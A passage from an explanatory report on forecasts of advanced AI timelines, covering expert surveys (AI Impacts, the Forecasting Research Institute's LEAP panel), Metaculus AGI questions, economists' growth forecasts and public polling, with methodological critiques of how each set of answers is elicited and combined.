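Some respondents may also have confused feasibility with adoption. Both definitions included a warning against this, but some people may still have misread the question because "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy without workers. Asking for two dates, one for when machines could do every job and one for when they actually will, would probably prevent this confusion.

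A job may also be more than a list of tasks. A head teacher has to decide what needs doing, take responsibility for it and keep the trust of parents, and respondents might not count any of that as a task. In that case HLMI and FAOL are different events, and the gap between their forecast dates is partly a delay that respondents expect, not a mistake. The simplest check is to ask the same people both questions side by side, and ask anyone who gives different dates to explain why.

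A survey could test several of these explanations at once by varying the preamble, the warm-up and the choice between "tasks" and "occupations", which would give eight versions of the question. If the 2,488 people who answered about HLMI or FAOL in 2023 had been divided equally among these versions, each would have had about 311 answers, three times as many as the FAOL question had in total in 2016.

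Two other results help in choosing between the dates. Grace and colleagues asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. At that rate, the median area would get there in 19 years, much closer to the 24-year forecast for HLMI than to the 93-year forecast for FAOL. That favors the earlier date, although machines won't be able to do everything until the slowest area gets there. The other result makes the HLMI date look too early. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics (it solved one in 2026), three years longer than they expected it to take to do every task. So even the tasks question seems to produce a date that people wouldn't reach if they thought about tasks one at a time.

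### How the answers become one curve

The gamma curve that Grace and colleagues fit to each person's three points gives the chance that the event has happened within $t$ years:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}\int_0^t s^{k-1}e^{-s/\theta}\,ds.$$

The number $k$ sets its shape, $\theta$ stretches it in time, and $\Gamma(k)$ makes the total probability 100%. A computer looks for the $k$ and $\theta$ that make the squared differences between the curve and the person's three probabilities as small as possible. The group's forecast for each year is the average of all $n$ people's curves:

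$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}F_j(t).$$

The curve fits well for someone who gave the median answers for HLMI (10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50). With $k \approx 1.7$ and $\theta \approx 14.5$, it passes almost exactly through the last two points and reaches 10% after about five and a half years.

A gamma curve fits some other people's answers badly, because a curve with two parameters can't always match three points. Adamczewski found that the worst fits match two of the points and miss the third. One respondent thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. The method counts this as a small error because the probabilities differ by less than ten percentage points, but it turns a real doubt into near certainty. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the group's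 dates hardly changed, so the bad fits for individuals mostly cancel out.

The way people's answers are combined matters more. Averaging their years instead of their probabilities gives useless results, because some people answer "never", which Grace and colleagues record as 100 million years. The average wait for a 50% chance of FAOL is 784,000 years, while the median is 70. Three answers of "never" among the roughly 390 people who got that version of the question would be enough to produce an average of about that size.

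Averaging probabilities avoids the problem but creates another. Suppose three people give an event a 2%, 5% and 80% chance of happening by some year. The average is 29%, which is far from what any of them believes, while the median is 5%. Opinions about FAOL are similarly divided. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of people with probabilities near 0% and another with probabilities near 100%. An average of 50% around 2116 therefore reflects a split between many researchers who are nearly certain that FAOL will have arrived by then and many who are nearly certain that it won't have, not uncertainty in a typical researcher.

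Adamczewski prefers to take the median person's probability in each year, and to merge the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast:

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, averaged | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculation of the averaged FAOL curve gives 2110 for the 50% date, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The merged forecast reaches 80% in 2103, before either of the other two, because it uses the median. The median is unaffected by how extreme the most skeptical people are, so it makes the group look more confident than averaging does.

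Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the average, and only moderate confidence in merging the two questions. He merges them because news reports have quoted the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, which makes researchers appear to expect full automation sooner than their answers as a whole suggest. But if the occupations question misled people, the merged date of 2073 is partly the result of a bad question, and if HLMI and FAOL are different events, it isn't the date of either.

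He is much more confident that the survey shows how widely people disagree. The middle half of respondents put the probability of full automation by 2048 at anywhere from 1% to 60%. Researchers seem unaware of how much they disagree. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

### Asking the same people again

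Most comparisons between surveys involve different people, so a change in the group's date could come from a change in who answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by surveying some of the 2016 participants again in 2019. Their 50% date for HLMI as a group moved from 2062 to 2076, which lengthened the expected wait from 46 years to 57. The group was small, and the change was not statistically significant.

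The same study also surveyed a new group of researchers, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. Grace and colleagues report that 524 of the 2,652 contacted took part. Their 50% date was 2060. Large groups therefore gave almost the same date in 2016, 2019 and 2022, even though the smaller group that answered twice moved by fourteen years. This makes the fall to 2047 in 2023 look like a real change of opinion. It also shows that a shift of a decade means little when it comes from a small sample.

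Surveying the same people again would also be a good way to study wording effects. Researchers could give each person the other framing a few months later, show them the two curves their answers imply, and ask which one they believe. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys never saw the curves that analysts drew from their answers.

### What such surveys can support

Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, so the surveys can't supply a date. Giving the framings equal weight is a reasonable convention, but the true date may fall outside the range of 2040 to 2057, and so might the answer to a third way of asking. Adamczewski urges people not to quote the median year alone, and suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. That is better than a single year, but it still depends on how he chose to merge the answers.

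Comparisons over time are more reliable because the wording stayed almost identical, so any bias in a question should affect each survey in about the same way. Among people who got the fixed-probabilities framing, forecasts for both HLMI and FAOL also moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Even the 34-year wait under the later-leaning framing in 2023 was shorter than the 37-year wait from both framings combined in 2022.

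The surveys are also good evidence against sweeping claims about what experts think, even if the respondents are poor forecasters. Many AI researchers take the idea of a tenfold acceleration seriously, since 53% of respondents gave the argument for one at least an about even chance of being right. But researchers don't generally expect it as soon as machines match people, since the median chance they gave it of happening within two years of that point was 20%. AI Impacts makes a similar case for the surveys as a whole, and advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates that show where more careful study is needed.

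Respondents gave the 2023 answers before reasoning models existed and before anyone had measured a speed-up inside an AI company. Opinion had already moved by thirteen years after a much smaller surprise. The gap between 2047 and the dates that forecasters published in November 2026 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI researchers disagree with those forecasters, because most of it could come from what has happened since the survey.

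## What do forecasting panels and economists expect?

AI Impacts surveys mostly new people each time, and nobody will be able to score the answers to its main questions for decades. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, started a panel to get around both problems. The white paper that introduced it, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions.

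The panel, known as LEAP, began with about 340 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. It also has 60 superforecasters. The same people answer a new set of questions in each round, or "wave", and the institute plans to continue for three years. Most questions have answers that anyone will eventually be able to look up, such as a benchmark score or the capacity of the world's data centers. This lets the institute find out who forecasts well and see what those people expect in the longer run.

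The experts' forecasts differed surprisingly little by profession. Across the first three waves, the institute compared pairs of expert groups 408 times and found a statistically significant difference in 32 cases, while chance alone would produce about 20. As a group, people in the AI industry did not expect much faster progress than economists did.

### When LEAP expects AGI

In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the arrival of AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much to run as the human labor and still qualify. This definition is similar to HLMI for desk work, except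 that the machine doesn't have to be cheaper than the worker.

The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. If $F(y)$ is the chance that AGI has arrived by year $y$ under that assumption, the overall chance is $0.8 \times F(y)$, which reaches 50% when $F(y) = 0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$. That is halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065, so a straight line between them puts the overall 50% date at about 2057.

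| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| about 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Even the corrected date is only approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of two separate sets of answers and may come from different people. In an invented panel of three, the first member gives AGI a 90% chance this century and, if it comes, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The second gives 80% and 20%. The third thinks AGI will come soon or not at all, and gives 30% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to a 40% chance by 2050. But multiplying each panelist's two answers gives 45%, 16% and 27%, so the median panelist thinks AGI by 2050 is 27% likely. To get a proper group forecast, an analyst would have to combine each person's two answers first.

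Superforecasters seem to expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2022. In a tournament that year, they gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. Applying the calculation above to the forecasts of LEAP's superforecasters gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. The two questions use different definitions of AGI and different judges, so the size of the change is uncertain.

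### Eight-hour tasks

In the eighth wave, experts and superforecasters also predicted when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. This question is closer to the trends that forecasters of automated research rely on. The median expert's date was 2030 and the median superforecaster's was 2028.

These dates are hard to reconcile with the same groups' short-term forecasts. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would reach eight hours nine months later, in September 2027. For that to take until 2030, each doubling after 2026 would have to take at least 29 months. Superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown, to a doubling every 10 to 20 months.

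Some panelists may have expected progress to slow that sharply. Others may have doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure an eight-hour horizon. Panelists may also have answered each question separately without comparing their answers. In any case, the short-term forecast was too low. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so the best model had nearly reached the experts' figure for the end of the year.

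### AI's place in history

LEAP's panelists also compared AI with past technologies using the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as the credit card. Level 8 is for technologies of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is for technologies of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10.

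In spring 2026, experts gave AI on average a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Level 9 is the most relevant to an acceleration because it is the level of agriculture, which brought about one of the two great accelerations in economic history. Adding levels 9 and 10, experts saw about a one in three chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. This is only a loose guide to growth, because agriculture took thousands of years to have its full effect.

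Panelists had answered the same question in summer 2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters took part both times. Among them, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026.

Nine months of rapid progress in AI moved the panel as a whole toward forecasting a larger impact, but many participants kept their views and some became more skeptical. Across all participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

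### The wave on AI research

The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, was about AI research and development. The Forecasting Research Institute designed it to learn about the idea that AI could set off an explosion in AI capabilities by improving itself, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The questions that the paper highlights address this idea indirectly, through things anyone can measure.

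The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The test is small, though. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that 33% meant solving five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together already solved three of them. Panelists also disagreed widely, and a quarter of superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

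Experts' other forecasts seem inconsistent with AI taking over research. The median expert expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee at the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million in autumn 2025, and $32 million at the end of 2040. That is growth of about 7% a year, slowing to 5%. If AI researchers were replacing human ones, value per employee might rise much faster, because companies could grow with very few staff. Experts also expected large data centers to reach 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, about 2.6 times the 2024 level and well within the International Energy Agency's projected range.

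In a question closer to full automation, panelists forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion or more. The median expert gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. The 5% figure is compatible with expecting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, because such companies would also need customers and investors.

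### What did the 23% mean?

LEAP's most disputed result came from its first wave, in which panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. In November 2025 the institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress and a 28% chance to slow progress.

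LEAP panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. They weren't asked how likely each scenario was. Their answers are metapredictions, forecasts of what a panel will later judge. Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) compares them to an election forecast. A candidate predicted to win 55% of the vote may have a 70% or 90% chance of winning, and we can't tell which from the vote share alone.

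In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal distinguishes three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" more than any other scenario, and what share of the panel will choose it. The institute asked the third question, described it in a footnote as the second, and reported the answers as if it had asked the first.

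These questions have different answers even for a perfectly consistent forecaster. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. This person thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% likely to choose it by mistake if not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 36\%.$$

For the third question, let $p$ be the chance of rapid progress, $a$ the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and $b$ the share who would choose it otherwise. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share, $s = pa + (1-p)b$. We can turn this around to find the probability behind an answer:

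$$p = \frac{s-b}{a-b}.$$

An answer of 23% implies a 4% chance of rapid progress if $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 20%. The implied chance rises to 16% if $b$ is 10% instead, and to 28% if $a$ is 70% and $b$ is 5%. Panelists didn't give their values for $a$ and $b$, so nobody can work out what chance they gave rapid progress.

Most panelists probably didn't do this calculation. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster has said that he misread it. If most panelists instead gave their own probability for each scenario, 23% may be close to what the institute first said it was, but there's no way to tell how many did.

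The institute chose this wording because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a panel vote gives it a result it can use to score forecasts and reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, also argued that the wording separates a stubborn person's own opinion from what that person expects informed colleagues to conclude. However, it makes the answers harder to interpret. A person who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress is quite likely, or may think the panel will vote almost at random.

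By early December the institute had corrected its report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". titotal recommends asking people directly for the chance of each scenario and adding a second question that can be scored. This would take panelists little extra time and would show how far their own beliefs differ from what they expect the panel to decide.

Bouchard's first complaint was that there was no scenario in which AI barely improves, which may have pushed people toward expecting more progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, make a song as good as a major label's, and unload a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard thought even this scenario had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming true by the end of 2030.

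One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that scenario. Skeptics therefore had an option to choose, but the descriptions could still have influenced what people considered normal. Bouchard's estimate looks too low for the programming part of the scenario, since METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours within months, but that result doesn't cover household robots. Because the scenario combines programming and robots, a panelist who expected fast progress in software and slow progress in robots had no good option.

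The AGI question from spring 2026 is a metaprediction too. Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. The problem is smaller here because the answers are probabilities. Someone who gives AGI itself an 80% chance, and thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not AGI exists, should answer $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$. The effect on the date could be larger, because a majority might recognize AGI only years after it arrives. The panel is also due to run for only three years, so someone would have to reconvene it to vote.

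### Two AGI questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make and update forecasts, has two main questions about when AGI will arrive, each with more than 1,700 forecasters. Each question defines AGI by a list of tests. The one with the easier tests, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a Turing test (convince judges in a text conversation that it is human) and score at least 90% on puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to.

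The Longterm Wiki lists four requirements for the harder question: a Turing test, a robotics test, and high scores on the benchmarks MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and APPS (programming problems). The Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and audio, and the judges try to identify the machine. In the robotics test, the system has to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

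| Question | Median in late October 2025 | Median in 2026 | Middle half of the 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | October 2027 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| "General" AI | June 2033 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

In 2026, the forecast dates for two Metaculus questions about AGI were 38 months apart, down from 68 months the previous autumn. Many people would call either date "the Metaculus forecast for AGI". The question with the later date also requires robotic skills, such as building a model car, which a system could lack and still do excellent AI research. Neither question requires AI to do research. Both also depend on someone running the tests, so a capable system could exist for a while before it counts.

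The answers to a third question are hard to reconcile with the other two. Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to their September 2027 date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before "general" AI. Adding medians is not strictly valid, and only 357 people answered the third question. Even so, the mismatch suggests that many forecasters either see the model car as a harder test than its place in a definition of AGI implies, or don't have the detailed requirements in mind when they answer.

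The Metaculus date of 2030 and the LEAP date of about 2057 are for different events, so the two groups may not disagree by the full 27 years. LEAP's definition doesn't require robotics, but it covers every desk job, limits the cost and needs a majority of the panel to agree. Metaculus requires one system to pass a few specific tests. The forecasters also differ, since Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, while the institute recruits LEAP's experts. Asking Metaculus users to forecast LEAP's definition, or LEAP's panelists to forecast the Metaculus tests, would show how much of the gap comes from the definition.

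### Rapid AI progress with 4% growth

A forecast for AGI does not settle when the economy would speed up. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to separate the two questions. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and AI policy organizations (called "AI experts"), 38 superforecasters and a sample of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, compared with about 15 minutes for the AI Impacts survey, and they paid experts $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the experts they invited completed it. The economists who did were younger and less often cited than those invited, but weighting the answers to correct for experience and region made little difference.

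Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios much like LEAP's. They then forecast the American economy overall and under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, automated researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%.

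| Median forecast of yearly US growth | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

Karger and colleagues summarize the rapid case as growth of around 4% a year. The US economy grew that fast from 1951 to 1973, though with faster population growth. At the 3.5% a year that economists forecast for the rapid case, the economy would double every 20 years instead of every 28, and in 2050 it would be 25% larger than in their overall forecast. This would be a real acceleration, but far smaller than a tenfold rise in the growth rate, which would mean growth of more than 20% a year.

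The medians leave out a wide range of possibilities. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would be above 7%, and the same chance that it would be below 1%. Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10%, the cap Karger and colleagues used when they combined the answers into one distribution.

The overall forecast of 2.5% is a poor guide to what economists think advanced AI would do, because they considered the rapid scenario unlikely. If they had expected growth of 10% in that scenario instead of 3.5%, the average across the three scenarios would have been only $0.14 \times 6.5 \approx 0.9$ percentage points higher, since they gave rapid progress a 14% chance. A forecaster could therefore expect explosive growth to follow rapid AI progress and still publish an overall forecast of about 3.4%.

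Other groups' forecasts for a world with advanced AI are somewhat higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports results from LEAP's tenth wave, in June and July 2026. The median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one in ten chance of at least 10%. The median forecast from 35 Metaculus forecasters was 7.4% world growth five years after AGI. These medians are all far below the 30% that Davidson calls explosive.

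### What the experts disagree about

People who predict different growth rates may disagree about how good AI will become or about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues divided the variation in long-run forecasts between these two sources and found that most of it came from different views about the economic effects. The economist Tom Cunningham has argued, by contrast, that disagreement about how good AI will become matters more.

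Disagreement about how much rapid AI progress would raise growth can affect economists' forecasts more than disagreement about how likely it is. Suppose two economists agree that growth will be 3.5% with rapid AI progress and 2.4% without it, but one gives rapid progress a 7% chance and the other 20%, roughly the 25th and 75th percentiles of economists' answers. Their overall growth forecasts differ by only $0.13 \times 1.1 \approx 0.14$ percentage points. If they instead agree on a 14% chance of rapid progress, but one expects it to bring 2% growth and the other 7%, their forecasts differ by $0.14 \times 5 = 0.7$ points, five times as much.

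The finding is weaker for the later dates because the scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for the late 2040s. Two people who both assume rapid progress up to 2030 may imagine very different AI twenty years later. Some apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be disagreement about how far AI will progress after 2030. Scenarios that also specified AI's abilities in 2045 would help separate the two.

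Still, better evidence about AI capabilities is unlikely to settle when growth will speed up. An economist could read METR's report on Anthropic, conclude that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027, and change their growth forecast only a little.

### Why economists expect so little

In their written explanations, economists most often pointed to slow and uneven adoption, as happened with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also expected shortages of energy, chips and data centers to limit how quickly companies could use AI, however capable it became. An aging population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change could cancel out some of the gains. In the rapid scenario, some economists thought that unrest or large numbers of people leaving work could hold growth back.

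Regulation can add to the delay. A drug that an AI designs in a day may still take years to get through trials and approval. Karger and colleagues told participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that rules, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing organizations might keep people from using it.

Even after everyone has adopted AI, the parts of the economy it can't speed up could limit total output if people want goods and services in fairly fixed proportions. Scarce computing power can limit AI research in the same way. Suppose half of all work can't be automated and the other half becomes almost instant. Moving the freed workers to the remaining half would roughly double output. If that doubling took twenty years, it would add about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth, and then the boost would end.

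Earlier estimates by economists are often smaller still. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects realistic near-term adoption to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most of the tasks AI can affect have low value or are too difficult for it to do reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. Their figure is based on estimates of which tasks GPT-4 could help with, so it is a poor guide to a world where AI surpasses people at most tasks.

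### The case for much faster growth

People who expect much faster growth think economists are comparing advanced AI with the wrong technologies. Unlike electricity or computers, AI and robots might replace labor in general, which would restore the old feedback loop between output and the number of workers. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models of this kind and found that growth can become hyperbolic if AI automates both production and research. In another model by Korinek, productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI, while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

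The economists surveyed don't seem to have had this kind of economy in mind. Even with rapid AI progress, the median economist expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% now. If that many people still have useful work to do, AI has not replaced labor in general, and growth of 3.5% is easier to understand. But high employment doesn't rule out explosive growth, because people might keep paid jobs that others prefer a human to do while machines produce most of the output.

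Their productivity forecasts are harder to reconcile with the scenario. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that doesn't come from adding workers or equipment, and in the long run it comes mainly from new technology. Economists expected it to be 1.5% a year in the late 2040s overall, and 2.5% with rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, automated researchers would by then have been able to do years of work in months for well over a decade. If the forecast is right, either most of the extra research runs into the limits that economists listed, or ideas become so hard to find that a huge increase in research effort does little more than maintain the usual pace.

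Adoption delays explain a slow start better than they explain low growth in the late 2040s, nearly twenty years after AI reaches the abilities in the rapid scenario. For growth to stay near 4% that long, some bottleneck has to last, such as energy, regulation or work that people insist on doing themselves.

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue for explosive growth, put the odds of it at about 50% by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor. They think regulation, physical limits or problems with controlling AI could prevent it. Their estimate is still far from the median economist's view.

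## What does the public expect?

The public can look more or less skeptical than experts about AI progress, depending on the question. Members of the public answered many of the same questions as the experts in LEAP and in the study of economists. They expected slower progress than the LEAP experts did, but slightly faster progress than the economists did. When pollsters ask Americans how many years away human-level AI is, the typical answer is about five, far sooner than AI researchers expect.

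### Public answers in the expert studies

In LEAP's spring 2026 wave, the median member of the public expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks in 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The groups were much closer when the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. The public's median was 3 hours, the experts' was 3.4 and the superforecasters' was 3.5.

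The public's two answers imply very different rates of progress. The record was 1.5 hours in April, so reaching 3 hours by December means one doubling in about eight months. Getting from 3 hours to 8 takes another 1.4 doublings, and if that takes until 2037, each doubling takes about seven years. The experts' answers also implied a slowdown, but only to one doubling every 29 months. The two groups probably gave similar forecasts for the end of the year because everyone could start from the current record. People have much less information to use when forecasting a date several years away.

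The public also expects AI to matter less than experts do. On the Technological Richter Scale, the public's average forecast for AI in 2040 was 7.25, well below the experts' 8.06 and barely higher than the public's 7.18 nine months earlier. LEAP weights its public sample to match the US population, but the sample consists largely of unusually engaged people from earlier studies, so it may not represent people who pay little attention to AI.

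In the economic study by Karger and colleagues, 401 members of the public completed the survey. On average, they put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 18%, compared with 14% for economists and 13% for superforecasters. They also expected slightly higher growth in the late 2040s than economists did, with a median forecast of 2.8% a year overall and 4.5% with rapid AI progress, compared with economists' medians of 2.5% and 3.5%.

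The public's extra four points for rapid progress may not reflect greater optimism. Someone with no idea what will happen might give each of the three scenarios a 33% chance, and the public's answers (41% slow, 41% moderate and 18% rapid) are closer to that than the economists'. Participants also saw historical data before they answered, which gave them a strong starting point for their growth forecasts. The groups' overall median growth forecasts for the late 2020s were all within a tenth of a percentage point of each other.

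### Direct questions about human-level AI

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that, by 2028, machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. A year later, AI researchers answered a similar question for *Forecasting AI Progress*, and as a group they gave a 50% chance by 2060.

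The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organization, has found even shorter timelines in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey series. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that in 2023 the median American adult expected artificial general intelligence in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. That puts human-level AI in 2028. AI researchers surveyed the same year gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

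Later AIMS results are similar. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports on a survey wave from November and December 2024 and describes the public as expecting general, human-like, sentient and superintelligent AI within two to five years. The institute ran another wave in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no forecast dates from it.

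The public gave earlier dates than researchers in these surveys, by about 32 years in the first comparison and 19 in the second. The second comparison is looser, because the Sentience Institute did not define its terms, while the researchers were given a demanding definition of HLMI. The Institute's respondents expected "general" AI before "human-level" AI, and superintelligence at the same time as human-level AI. Many of them probably didn't distinguish between the terms, though someone who expects an intelligence explosion might give human-level AI and superintelligence the same date.

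A person who takes "artificial general intelligence" to mean a better ChatGPT could reasonably expect it in two years. In December 2023, Metaculus forecasters expected "weakly general" AI in 2026, about three years away.

Loose definitions can't fully explain the early dates, because Zhang and Dafoe defined their machines and still got one. Their median of 54% is close to "fifty-fifty", which people often say when they have no idea. If many respondents answered that way, the median would be near 50% whichever year they were asked about.

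### When researchers and the public get the same question

Comparing the two groups is fairer when both answer the same question, with the same definition. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that did this with 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The question was about AI that can perceive and feel, not about what AI can do, so the dates people gave are only weak evidence of when an acceleration will begin. But the survey shows how the two groups differ when the wording is the same. As in the AI Impacts surveys, some people gave years and others gave probabilities.

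| Median answer about AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that it already existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that it will never exist | 10% | 25% |

The public no longer gives dates several decades earlier than the other group. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' median dates.

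The typical member of the public thought it more likely than the typical researcher did that such AI already existed, and also more likely that it never would. The public will therefore seem to expect it earlier or later than researchers do, depending on which of these beliefs a question brings out.

Later that year, AIMS respondents gave a single guess in answer to a similar question, "If you had to guess, how many years from now" will AIs be sentient? Their typical answer, two to five years, is more than twenty years earlier than the 2050 date but close to 2030, the date at which Dreksler's respondents saw a 10% chance. People who guess "five years" may mean that AIs could be sentient by then, not that there is a 50% chance of it.

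Different samples could also explain part of this gap. Pauketat and colleagues compared a nationally representative sample with one from Prolific, an online research platform, and found significant differences on 82% of the survey's items. For example, 64% of the Prolific sample had talked with an AI, compared with 29% of the representative sample. Karger and colleagues also recruited their public sample online, so their participants may know more about AI than most Americans.

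### "Already" and "never"

In the representative AIMS sample from late 2024, 17% of people said that sentient AI already exists and another 38% weren't sure. If the 17% answer "zero years" when asked how long sentient AI will take, the median for the whole group drops to the 40th percentile of everyone else's answers.

Whether one counts people who answer "never" can matter far more. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed a random sample of Swedish adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 people (about 25% of those invited) responded. Respondents first said whether AI would lead to a given development, and only those who said yes were then asked to choose the period in which it would happen.

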